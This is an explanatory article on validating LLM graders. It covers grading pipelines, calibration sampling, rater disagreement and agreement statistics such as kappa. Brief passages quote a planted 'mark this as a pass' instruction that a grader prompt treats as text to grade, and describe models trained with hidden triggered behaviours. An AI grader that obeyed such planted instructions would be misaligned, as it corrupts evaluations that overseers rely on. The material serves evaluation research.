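# Validating LLM graders and handling their intermediate outputs in evaluations

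## What is an LLM grader, and what does it produce besides a grade?

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores the output of another AI system, called the subject model. It reads a response and written instructions, then returns a verdict, which may be a label such as "pass", a number, or a preference between two responses. Research papers usually call the grader a "judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call it an "autorater" or "autograder".

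Graders came into use because older scoring methods fail on open-ended answers. A program can check a multiple-choice letter. For translations and summaries, researchers relied for years on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text. These metrics give low scores to good answers that use different wording and high scores to wrong answers that repeat most of the reference. People can grade open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave both reasons for testing GPT-4 as a grader of chatbot conversations. They reported that it agreed with human raters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice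 to that paper. RAND, an American research institute, gives similar reasons for using graders but warns that existing ones show bias and depart from expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

Suppose a medical chatbot has a safety rule that it must never advise a user to take more than the dose on the packet. An evaluator wants to know how often the chatbot breaks this rule, so a grader checks its responses and flags those that break it.

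### One response through a grading run

A user asks whether she may take twice the packet dose for a bad headache, and the chatbot answers that a double dose is fine for a day or two. The evaluation code then assembles a prompt for the grader from the question, the response and a rubric (the written criteria for the grade). Here the rubric splits the safety rule into two criteria: the response recommends a dose, and that dose exceeds the one on the packet. The code may also add a reference answer, which shows what a correct response contains, such as "Keep to the packet dose and ask a pharmacist if the pain lasts."

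*RubricArmor* (2026) includes a complete grading prompt of this sort. The grader receives one criterion at a time and must not add requirements. It must also treat any instructions in the response as text to grade, because a response might contain a line such as "mark this as a pass".

The *RubricArmor* prompt requires the grader to write a short reason followed by the verdict, in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. A language model produces text from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it, so the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Even then, it may misdescribe how the model arrived at its grade. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes several other designs for the same criterion, including one that puts the verdict before the explanation, one that requires the explanation field to stay empty, and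 one that replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10. Many current models also produce a long reasoning trace before their visible answer. Norman and colleagues switched this trace off in seven of their 21 graders, to keep the graders comparable and because the trace could use up the output allowance and cut off the verdict.

The grader marks both criteria as met for the double-dose response, and the two marks together give a verdict of "violation". *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading by rubric, allows a third mark besides "met" and "unmet", which is "cannot assess", for when the grader cannot tell. Without that option the grader has to guess, and a guess looks like any other mark in the records.

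A program then has to find the verdict in the grader's text, a step called parsing. Zheng and colleagues told their graders to end with a letter between double square brackets. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 broke the required format in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases, while GPT-4 never did. These are old models, and the rates matter less than what the code does when parsing fails. If it records "no violation" whenever it finds no verdict, formatting errors make the chatbot look safer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists parse status and fallback behaviour among the things a grader audit should cover.

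The last step is aggregation, which turns many verdicts into one benchmark score. For the medical chatbot this can be simply the share of responses with a violation verdict. Rubrics with many criteria need more. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, gives each criterion $r$ of a task $q$ a weight $w_{q,r}$ and a mark $y_{q,r}$ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The score for the task is

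$$s_q = \frac{\sum_r w_{q,r}\, y_{q,r}}{\sum_r w_{q,r}}$$

and the benchmark score is the plain average of $s_q$ over all tasks. A report that passes criteria of weight 3 and 1 but fails one of weight 2 therefore gets 4/6, or about 0.67, and a task with thirty criteria counts for no more than a task with three.

Choices at this stage can change a score even when every verdict stays the same. An early benchmark in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared each subject model with a fixed baseline model and gave 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It counted each "significant" win or loss three times, so one significant win and one ordinary loss average 7.5. If each verdict counted once, they would average 5.

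### Single-response, pairwise and reference-based grading

The medical grader does single-response grading, which means it applies the rubric to one response. Yan recommends this form in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* for fairly objective checks, such as whether a response violates a policy or stays faithful to a source text.

In pairwise grading, the grader sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. For example, an evaluator might show it two chatbots' letters of condolence and ask which has the better tone. Yan finds pairwise grading more dependable for subjective qualities like tone. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) attributes this advantage to each response giving the grader something to compare the other with, but also lists several drawbacks. The order of the two responses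 can sway the verdict, so evaluators often grade each pair in both orders. Length and tone also sway pairwise verdicts more than single-response scores, though responses written to fool the grader are more likely to succeed when it scores them singly. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten responses to 4,950 for a hundred.

Sorting methods that skip most pairs would reduce this work, but they assume consistent preferences, which graders do not always have. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a grader may prefer the first response to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. Direct comparisons can also contradict individual scores. For example, a response that scores 5 on its own may lose to one that scored 4.

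Reference-based grading gives the grader a correct or exemplary answer. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the grader marks a student's solution to a maths problem using a rubric and a reference answer, so the verdict depends on missing steps and on decisions about partial credit. A reference can be added to either of the other forms of grading, as in the *Chatbot Arena* benchmark, where the grader compared two responses and was also given a reference answer.

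An LLM grader can write its own reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with two chatbots' answers in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It failed in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading. In some of those 6, it had copied the chatbot's mistake into its own working. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 correctly answered 19 when asked separately, but when it could see a faulty solution, it repeated that solution and arrived at 20. Failures fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 answer each question without seeing the responses and then put that answer into the grading prompt as the reference. The sample is tiny, but it shows how text that a grader wrote can become the standard of correctness without a person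 checking it.

### The intermediate outputs and their users

During a run, the grader and the code around it produce many intermediate outputs besides the verdict. The table lists the main kinds.

| Intermediate output | In the running example | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale (written explanation) and longer reasoning | "The response tells the user that a double dose is fine" | An operator checks a flagged response |
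| Marks per criterion | "Recommends a dose" met; "exceeds the packet dose" met | An engineer finds the criterion that causes errors |
| Extracted answer | "A double dose for a day or two" | A labeller goes straight to the relevant passage |
| Draft reference answer | "Keep to the packet dose" | A labeller or another grader compares responses with it |
| Notes and provisional verdicts | Verdicts from repeated runs | An operator sees which cases are unstable |
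| Parsing record | Whether the code found a verdict, and what it entered if not | An engineer separates software faults from grading errors |

This material affects four kinds of user differently. One is the labeller, who produces the reference labels (usually human) that evaluators check the grader against. A rationale can save labellers time and help them notice something they would miss when tired, but it can also change the label. Zheng and colleagues showed human raters GPT-4's explanation when their votes differed from GPT-4's. The raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These percentages don't show whether the raters were correcting slips or being swayed by a fluent argument.

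An engineer debugging the rubric needs the grader's marks and reasoning, because the verdict alone does not show which criterion went wrong. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends keeping the grader's logs as well as the subject model's. It also recommends reading transcripts to find failures that average scores hide, and refining rubrics on early outputs while recording each change and its effect.

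The operator, who runs the evaluation or acts on its results, will want to see which advice in a response the grader flagged before she delays the medical chatbot's release over it.

Developers can also use an old grader's stored verdicts and rationales to build a new grader, either by training it on them or by placing a few in its prompt as examples. Zheng and colleagues placed three judgements written by GPT-4 in GPT-4's own grading prompt. The share of cases in which it kept its verdict after the two responses were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They added that high consistency might not mean high accuracy, and that the examples might have introduced new biases.

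### Reliability and validity

That caution rests on an old distinction in measurement theory between reliability and validity. A grader is reliable if it gives the same response the same verdict each time, and valid if its verdicts measure what the evaluator set out to measure, which researchers call the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error harms reliability by making results vary from run to run, while systematic error harms validity by pushing results the same way every time.

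Suppose the medical grader flags every response that mentions an excessive dose. A user asks about doubling the dose, and the chatbot replies, "No. Twice the packet dose could damage your liver." The grader flags this reply on each of a hundred runs. It is perfectly reliable on this case but wrong every time, because the chatbot mentioned the dose to warn against it. Averaging over more runs would not help, because the error is not random.

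*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which several LLM agents worked as a team. The evaluation was meant to measure falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the grader's verdicts counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was marked as hallucinating. Labels from three capable graders reproduced the error under the same scoring, which suggests that using a stronger model would not have fixed it. The error also affected some of the compared conditions more than others, so it biased the result instead of merely adding noise.

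A well-worded question does not guarantee validity either. Norman and colleagues ran graders repeatedly on the same pairs of responses to measure test–retest reliability, a grader's agreement with itself. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored highest of the 16 graders in this test, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the worst position bias in the study, 0.192, which means that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. A grader that always chose the first response, regardless of content, would have perfect test–retest reliability.

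A grader can also look steady because it misses changes that should affect the grade. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to texts, some affecting only style and others affecting something the grade should reflect. Their seven graders scored 0.945 for keeping grades steady under the irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to the relevant ones. They tended to detect when an edit made a claim broader, but largely missed when it made the claim's commitment stronger. A medical grader with this weakness might treat "some people take a double dose" and "take a double dose" alike.

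Evaluators can measure reliability just by running the grader repeatedly on the same responses. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, and separately reports a comparison with expert labels on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. Checking validity requires a comparison like this one, because only a standard from outside the grader can expose an error that the grader repeats every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for human judgements on a representative sample of the responses.

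## Which human labels should a grader be checked against?

To measure how often the medical grader is wrong, an evaluator asks people to label some of the chatbot's responses and compares their labels with the grader's verdicts. The responses with both a human label and a grader verdict form the calibration set. The grader's error rates on this set apply to the whole evaluation only if the set's responses resemble the rest, and only to the extent that the human labels are correct.

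### Drawing the sample

Suppose the chatbot has answered 10,000 questions about medicines, and the grader has flagged 1,250 of the answers as violations. The simplest calibration set is a random sample of all 10,000 answers. Examples that an engineer writes to illustrate the rubric are a poor substitute, because they tend to be clearer than real answers. Answers from last year's chatbot are also risky, because a new model may break the rule in new ways.

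A random sample of 600 would contain only about 75 flagged answers, too few to examine false alarms closely. Evaluators therefore often use a stratified sample, in which they divide the responses into groups (strata) and draw more heavily from the rarer ones. Here, pharmacists label one in five of the flagged answers and one in 25 of the others. The evaluator shuffles the two groups together so that the pharmacists can't tell which answers the grader flagged.

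| Grader's verdict | Answers labelled | Violations found | Answers each one represents | Estimated violations among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 350 | 8 | 25 | 200 |

The raw counts are misleading because the sample contains far too many flagged answers. In the sample, 168 of 600 answers (28%) break the rule, but the weighted estimate is 1,000 of 10,000 (10%). Weighting also lowers the grader's estimated sensitivity, the share of true violations that it flags, from 95% (160 of 168) to 80% (800 of 1,000). It raises the estimated specificity, the share of harmless answers that the grader leaves unflagged, from 79% to 95%.

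Labeling more flagged answers doesn't help find the violations the grader misses, because those are all in unflagged answers. An evaluator worried about misses can make a third stratum of suspicious unflagged answers, such as those with a number next to "tablets" or "mg", and sample it heavily too.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) checked graders that decided whether a model had refused to help with research misconduct against human labels. Three people independently labelled a stratified sample of 1,000 responses from the 21,600 that 16 subject models had produced.

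### How many labels are enough?

If a grader has the same probability $p$ of error on each response, and the errors are independent, the number of errors in $n$ responses follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the estimated error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table shows what an evaluator can conclude after finding errors in 10% of a random sample. The last column uses the Wilson method, which works better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when errors are few.

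| Labelled responses | Errors found | Standard error | 95% interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.2 points | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 2.1 points | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 points | 8.3% to 12.0% |

With 50 labels, the evaluator can't tell a good grader from one that is wrong on a fifth of responses. A grader that is wrong on 10% of responses has about a one in nine chance of making at most two errors on those 50, and so appearing at least 96% accurate.

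Sensitivity is harder to estimate because only the violations count towards it. A random sample of 200 answers contains about 20 violations. If the grader catches 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the interval runs from 58% to 92%. In the stratified sample, the estimate depends mainly on the eight violations found among the 350 unflagged answers. Those eight are consistent with about 100 to 390 misses in the full set, which puts sensitivity between roughly 67% and 89%. A plain random sample of 600 would estimate sensitivity about as precisely.

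The formula also assumes independent responses. Five answers to the same question are likely to share faults, so they provide less information than answers to five different questions. Having three pharmacists label one answer makes its label more dependable, but the answer still counts as one response.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, suggests 30 to 50 expert labels and a final test on 15 to 20 new examples. That is enough to expose a badly broken grader, but a grader that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 new examples right. The guide also recommends resampling the labelled data ten times to prove that high scores aren't luck. Resampling can't reveal errors that don't appear in the original sample, so a grader that made no errors there will have none in any resample.

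### Experts, lay raters and repeated labels

Chrome for Developers calls 30 labels from an expert "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts, but gives no data for this. Each option has a different weakness. If lay raters don't know that a cold remedy already contains paracetamol, 300 of their labels will measure the grader precisely against a wrong standard. Thirty expert labels avoid that mistake but leave a wide margin of error, since three errors in 30 are compatible with a true error rate from 3% to 26%.

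The choice of rater also depends on what the grader is meant to measure. A pharmacist is better placed to judge whether a dose exceeds the packet limit, but ordinary users are better placed to judge whether they would take a remark as permission to double the dose.

A single rater is cheap, but the evaluator will then tune the grader to that person's habits. Two raters expose disagreements, and a third can break ties on a yes-or-no question. If only one expert is available, Chrome for Developers suggests having them relabel a random tenth of the examples a week later without seeing the earlier labels. If the new labels often contradict the old ones, the rubric is unstable.

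Using several raters also lets the evaluator compare the grader's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another. The three annotators in *SciIntBench* agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.852 to 0.894. The main grader, GPT-5.5, reached 0.857 against their consensus labels. Without the human figures, a reader could not tell whether 0.857 reflected a weak grader or a task on which people also disagree.

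### When competent raters disagree

Suppose the chatbot writes, "Some people find that a second tablet helps." Two pharmacists could label this differently without either making a careless mistake. One labels it a violation because a user in pain would take it as permission. The other doesn't, because the sentence only reports what some people do.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two causes of such disputes: ambiguity, where the raters lack the context to infer what a speaker meant, and vagueness, where the rubric relies on a poorly defined concept. "Recommends" is vague here, and a sentence in the rubric about hints and anecdotes would probably settle the matter. Chrome for Developers handles low agreement by having the experts compare their reasons on the disputed cases, revise the rubric and label again until kappa reaches 0.61. Experts who keep relabelling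 the same 50 examples may end up agreeing only about those examples, so they need a fresh sample to test the new wording.

Other disagreements remain even when the rubric is clear, because people hold different views about, say, how blunt a helpful answer should be. The evaluator then has to decide what to store when, for example, three of five pharmacists call an answer a violation.

| Method | Stored label | Strength | Weakness |
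|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Violation" | Outvotes an occasional slip | A 3–2 split looks the same as 5–0 |
| Adjudication | The decision of a senior pharmacist who has read both sides' reasons | Corrects factual mistakes and produces reasons that can improve the rubric | In a real dispute, one person's reading prevails |
| Whole distribution | 60% "violation", 40% "no violation" | Preserves the disagreement | Needs many raters and gives no single answer |

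Adjudication suits disputes that a fact can settle, such as the strength of a tablet. For disputes about judgement, the distribution of labels represents the raters' views more faithfully, though five raters give only a rough estimate of it. The standard error of that 60% is 22 percentage points. The individual labels are worth keeping with either method, because the split can't be recovered if only the majority label is stored.

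Even the whole distribution of ratings can mislead if each rater had to pick one option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forced choice hides cases where a rater considers more than one rating reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. They propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable.

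Suppose ten pharmacists must choose, and three pick "violation" while seven pick "no violation". Perhaps the seven consider "violation" indefensible. Or perhaps some of them thought both labels reasonable and gave the chatbot the benefit of the doubt. Let $v$ be the share who pick "violation", and let $\beta$ be the share of the others who would also accept that label. If raters make no slips, the share of all raters who would accept "violation" is

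$$a = v + \beta(1-v)$$

With $v = 0.3$, this share is 30% if $\beta = 0$ and 51% if $\beta = 0.3$. An evaluator who counts an answer as a violation when at least half the raters would accept that label therefore needs to know $\beta$, but can't determine it from the forced choices. The cut-off of one half is a policy decision too. For a dangerous overdose, an evaluator might act when only a fifth of pharmacists would accept "violation".

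A grader also has to break such ties. If it tends to choose "violation" and the pharmacists tend to choose the other label, it will look inaccurate even when the grader and the pharmacists would accept the same labels as reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a grader by its agreement with forced-choice labels could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the grader selected with response sets. They measured performance on practical uses such as filtering content and estimating how common a property is.

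The preprint *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports a test with eight LLMs. When the models graded the fluency of summaries, their $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so they broke ties very differently. The human raters in the datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets by trying values of $\beta$ within the range measured in the models. The results therefore show how much damage indeterminacy could do, but not how often human labellers cause it.

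Guerdan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to define the missing option. The medical rubric could include an "unclear" option for raters to use whenever a reasonable reader could take the answer either way. Where that is impossible, they recommend response sets, which may take raters more effort. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small subset and estimate $\beta$ from these pairs. In their experiments, 100 pairs worked almost as well as complete information.

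### Criteria drift and freezing a rubric

Raters also change their minds about the criteria as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and automated checks while its user marks outputs as good or bad. The outputs were names of people, companies and other entities that an LLM had extracted from tweets.

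Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those labels look consistent but no longer reflect what the rater thinks.

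Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have led to stable criteria, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. This is a conjecture from a small study with short sessions. But the finding that criteria shifted is about how people label, so newer models do not make it obsolete.

A rubric written before anyone has read real outputs will probably need changes. But if raters keep changing it during labelling, early and late labels will measure different things. A practical compromise is to revise the rubric on a pilot sample, freeze it, and then label a fresh calibration set. If a serious gap appears then, the evaluator should record a new version of the rubric and have the raters revisit the earlier responses. A new subject model requires another pilot, because it may produce errors that the old rubric doesn't cover.

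Some changes to the grading criteria deserve more suspicion than others. A pharmacist who notices that the chatbot recommends two products with the same ingredient has found a real gap in the criteria. But if the pharmacist starts to tolerate small overdoses because the chatbot suggests them so often, the standard has shifted to fit the model being graded. Someone who hasn't seen the model's results can help tell these changes apart.

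### Checking final labels or single decisions

The medical verdict combines two marks, so the pharmacists could label each mark or only the verdict. Labels for each mark help an engineer find faults, but checking against them can miss errors in how the marks combine. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Take one tablet. Hospitals sometimes give two." A grader that sees one criterion at a time correctly finds a recommended dose. When asked whether the dose exceeds the packet limit, it may apply that question to the hospital's two tablets and return yes. Each mark is defensible by itself, but the combined verdict is a false violation.

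Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, validated the final labels from which they calculated their results, because the combination of small decisions in their grading pipeline could be wrong even when most of the decisions were correct. They trained language models to describe hidden behaviours acquired in earlier training, such as switching to French after a certain string of characters. LLM graders decided whether each description matched the true behaviour, sorted the failures into categories, and judged how general the successful descriptions were.

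The researchers drew three stratified samples of 173, 97 and 69 responses, one for each grading task. The six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them saw the grader's verdict or which method had produced a response. The researchers finalised the instructions before labelling began.

Because the samples over-represented rare categories, the researchers reweighted the results, much as in the pharmacists' table. For the failed descriptions, they calculated

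$$\hat H = \sum_c w_c h_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of failures that the grader put in category $c$, and $h_c$ is the share of rater votes in that category that called the described behaviour made up. Multiplying $\hat H$ by the share of all responses that failed gives a corrected hallucination rate.

| Source of the labels | Older method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM grader | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
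| All six raters | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.67 |
| AI raters only | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.62 |
| Volunteers only | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.27 |

The new method hallucinated less according to every group, but by a smaller margin than the grader had reported. Other figures held up less well. When judging whether a description matched the true behaviour, the grader gave about 25% more positive labels than the human majority. On one training set it counted 420 descriptions as correct and general, but correcting this count with the raters' labels reduced it to roughly 110 to 150. The ranking of the two methods stayed the same after correction for six of the seven hidden behaviours. However, the correction for each behaviour uses about seven responses per verdict for each method, and a grader that is right on all seven could still be wrong a third of the time.

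The check also covered only the grades of individual responses, while the main result counted a prompt as a success if any of its five responses matched the hidden behaviour. This rule raises the false positive rate. If a grader has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each bad response, independently of the others, it will wrongly count about 23% of prompts with five bad responses as successes.

On the matching task, the grader agreed much more with the first author (kappa 0.61) than with the volunteers' majority label (0.31). Expertise may explain the gap, but the author may also have shared the assumptions behind the grader's instructions. The comparison is further weakened because the volunteers labelled only part of the sample.

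The two AI raters can show that a verdict depends on which model gives it, and their disagreements with the grader can reveal cases that a person should examine. They cannot establish that a verdict matches human judgement, because language models may share the same mistakes. In the third task, where every description had already passed the grader's matching test, human raters rejected 36% of the grader's judgements and the AI raters rejected only 14%. In *SciIntBench*, the two LLM graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.942, which was higher than the agreement between any pair of human annotators or between either grader and the human consensus. The 0.942 comes from a much larger set of responses, so the comparison is approximate, but an evaluator who relied on that figure alone would have overestimated how well the graders match human judgement.

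AI raters are more useful for choosing which answers humans should label. In the medical evaluation, another model could read all 8,750 unflagged answers and pick out the suspicious ones for the third stratum. The pharmacists would then label a sample of those answers and a sample of the ones that neither model flagged.

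## How is agreement with humans measured, and what does a figure show?

Suppose the evaluator tests an earlier version of the medical chatbot, which breaks the dose rule more often than the current one. Pharmacists label a random sample of 200 responses and find 40 violations. The grader flags 50 of the 200, 32 of them correctly.

| | Pharmacists: violation | Pharmacists: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
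| Grader: flagged | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Grader: not flagged | 8 | 142 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses that the grader and the pharmacists label the same way. Here it is (32 + 142) / 200, or 87%. Sensitivity is 32/40 = 0.80, and specificity is 142/160 = 0.89.

An agreement of 87% sounds reassuring, but a program that never flags anything would reach 80% on this sample, because 160 of the responses are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach if they gave out each label at their usual rates without reading the responses. The grader flags 25% of responses and the pharmacists 20%, so by chance both would choose "violation" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of responses and "no violation" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. Chance agreement $p_e$ is therefore 0.65. With observed agreement $p_o$ of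 0.87,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.87 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.63$$

The grader's agreement is 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 35. For the program that never flags anything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 80%, so its kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

Researchers often describe these numbers with verbal labels. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1977 on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The kappa of 0.61 that Chrome for Developers recommends is at the bottom of the "substantial" band. The medical grader's 0.63 is just inside it, but with 200 responses the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.76. The labels also don't account for the consequences of an error.

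Kappa gives equal weight to missed violations and false alarms. Suppose another grader also makes 26 errors on these responses, but 18 are missed violations and 8 are false alarms. Its agreement is still 87%, and its kappa is 0.55. But its sensitivity is 0.55, so it misses nearly half of the dangerous responses. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate the measure that matters to them.

### Why kappa changes with the share of violations

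The next table keeps the medical grader's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how common violations are.

| Share of responses that are violations | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 50% | 0.69 | 88% |
| 20% | 87% | 65% | 0.63 | 64% |
| 10% | 88% | 76% | 0.51 | 44% |
| 5% | 88% | 82% | 0.36 | 27% |
| 1% | 89% | 87% | 0.11 | 7% |

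Raw agreement rises slightly down the table while kappa falls sharply. The low kappas reflect a practical problem, because when violations are rare, false alarms from the many harmless responses outnumber the correct flags. But the grader is equally good at telling violations from harmless responses in every row. So if one grader has a kappa of 0.36 on one set of responses and another has 0.63 on a different set, the first isn't necessarily worse. Sensitivity and specificity are easier to compare across sets, though they can also change if the violations in one set are subtler.

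Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case in RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. Its standard software always puts the better answer first, so every reference label is "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 however accurate the grader is. When the researchers randomised the order, their graders' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

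Stratified sampling also changes the balance. In the sample of 600 answers from the previous section, agreement is 84% using the raw counts but 93.5% using the weighted counts. Kappa should also be calculated from the weighted counts, although in that example it rises only from 0.65 to 0.68.

### Severity scores, several raters and rankings

Plain kappa suits two raters and labels with no order. If the pharmacists and the grader instead rate each response from 1 (harmless) to 4 (dangerous), plain kappa counts a 3 in place of a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 in place of a 4. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger gaps:

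$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of responses that the grader scores $i$ and the human scores $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. With the common quadratic weights, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a one-point gap gets a penalty of 1 and a three-point gap gets a penalty of 9.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of kappa. One grader scored how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered, on a five-level scale, and reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.84 against the majority label of five experts. Plain kappa was 0.82 for the yes-or-no question of whether a proposed law met a scientific requirement. Only the 0.84 includes partial credit for near misses, so the higher figure doesn't show that the grader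 was better at judging equations.

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or when some raters have labelled only part of the sample. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels given to the same response and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across responses. The evaluator chooses how to count disagreement, so alpha works for categories, ordered scores and measurements. For the 200 medical responses, $D_o$ is 0.13 and $D_e$ is 0.35, which gives 0.63, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Han and colleagues had three experts score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and used a version of alpha for ordered scores. It came to 0.79.

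An evaluator should not compute a single alpha across the grader and a large group of humans. With five pharmacists and one grader, only 5 of the 15 possible pairs of raters include the grader, so close agreement among the pharmacists can hide a poor grader.

Rank correlation compares orderings instead of labels. Spearman's version ranks the responses once by the grader's scores and once by the humans' scores. If there are no ties, it is

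$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a response's two ranks and $n$ is the number of responses. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It suits an evaluator who wants to put the most dangerous responses at the top of a review queue, or to find the best of several chatbots.

A correlation doesn't show whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. If the grader rates every response one point higher than the pharmacists do, the correlation is perfect even though the two never agree. That is harmless in a review queue, but it would distort a count of responses rated "dangerous". Han and colleagues therefore used correlation only as a first filter. Their 54 graders compared answers with a reference. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, and 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

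### Raw agreement and kappa in a study of 21 graders

Evaluators often justify a grader by quoting its raw agreement with humans. Norman and colleagues tested how misleading this is by running 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgements, including those from their tests of consistency and bias. They call raw agreement "exact match".

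| Benchmark | What the reference labels record | Exact match | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2,391 pairs) | Which chatbot answer human experts preferred, with ties allowed | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench (2,981 pairs) | Which answer is known to be better | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

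The researchers conclude that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points for every grader, and that a grader advertised as having "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48. The arithmetic does not support this. If two labels are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. With three, chance agreement is one third and kappa is 0.78.

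For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48 on the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be about 71%. With two labels, the humans and the grader would both have to favor the same one, each choosing it on more than four-fifths of the pairs, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced. They attribute the large gap to this balance, but balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the medical table shows.

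Ties are a more likely explanation. The researchers calculated exact match only on pairs that humans did not label a tie, but they assumed three labels, including ties, when they explained kappa. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%. Agreement could plausibly drop that far once ties are included, because a grader that always names a winner gets every human tie wrong. If so, each grader's exact match and kappa were calculated on different sets of pairs.

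RewardBench can serve as a check because its labels have no ties. With two balanced labels, the graders' exact-match scores predict an average gap of about 9 points, close to the reported 10. The same calculation for MT-Bench predicts 17 points, less than half of the reported 39. The gaps of 33 to 41 points therefore don't measure the effect of chance correction, though Norman and colleagues are right that evaluators should report kappa.

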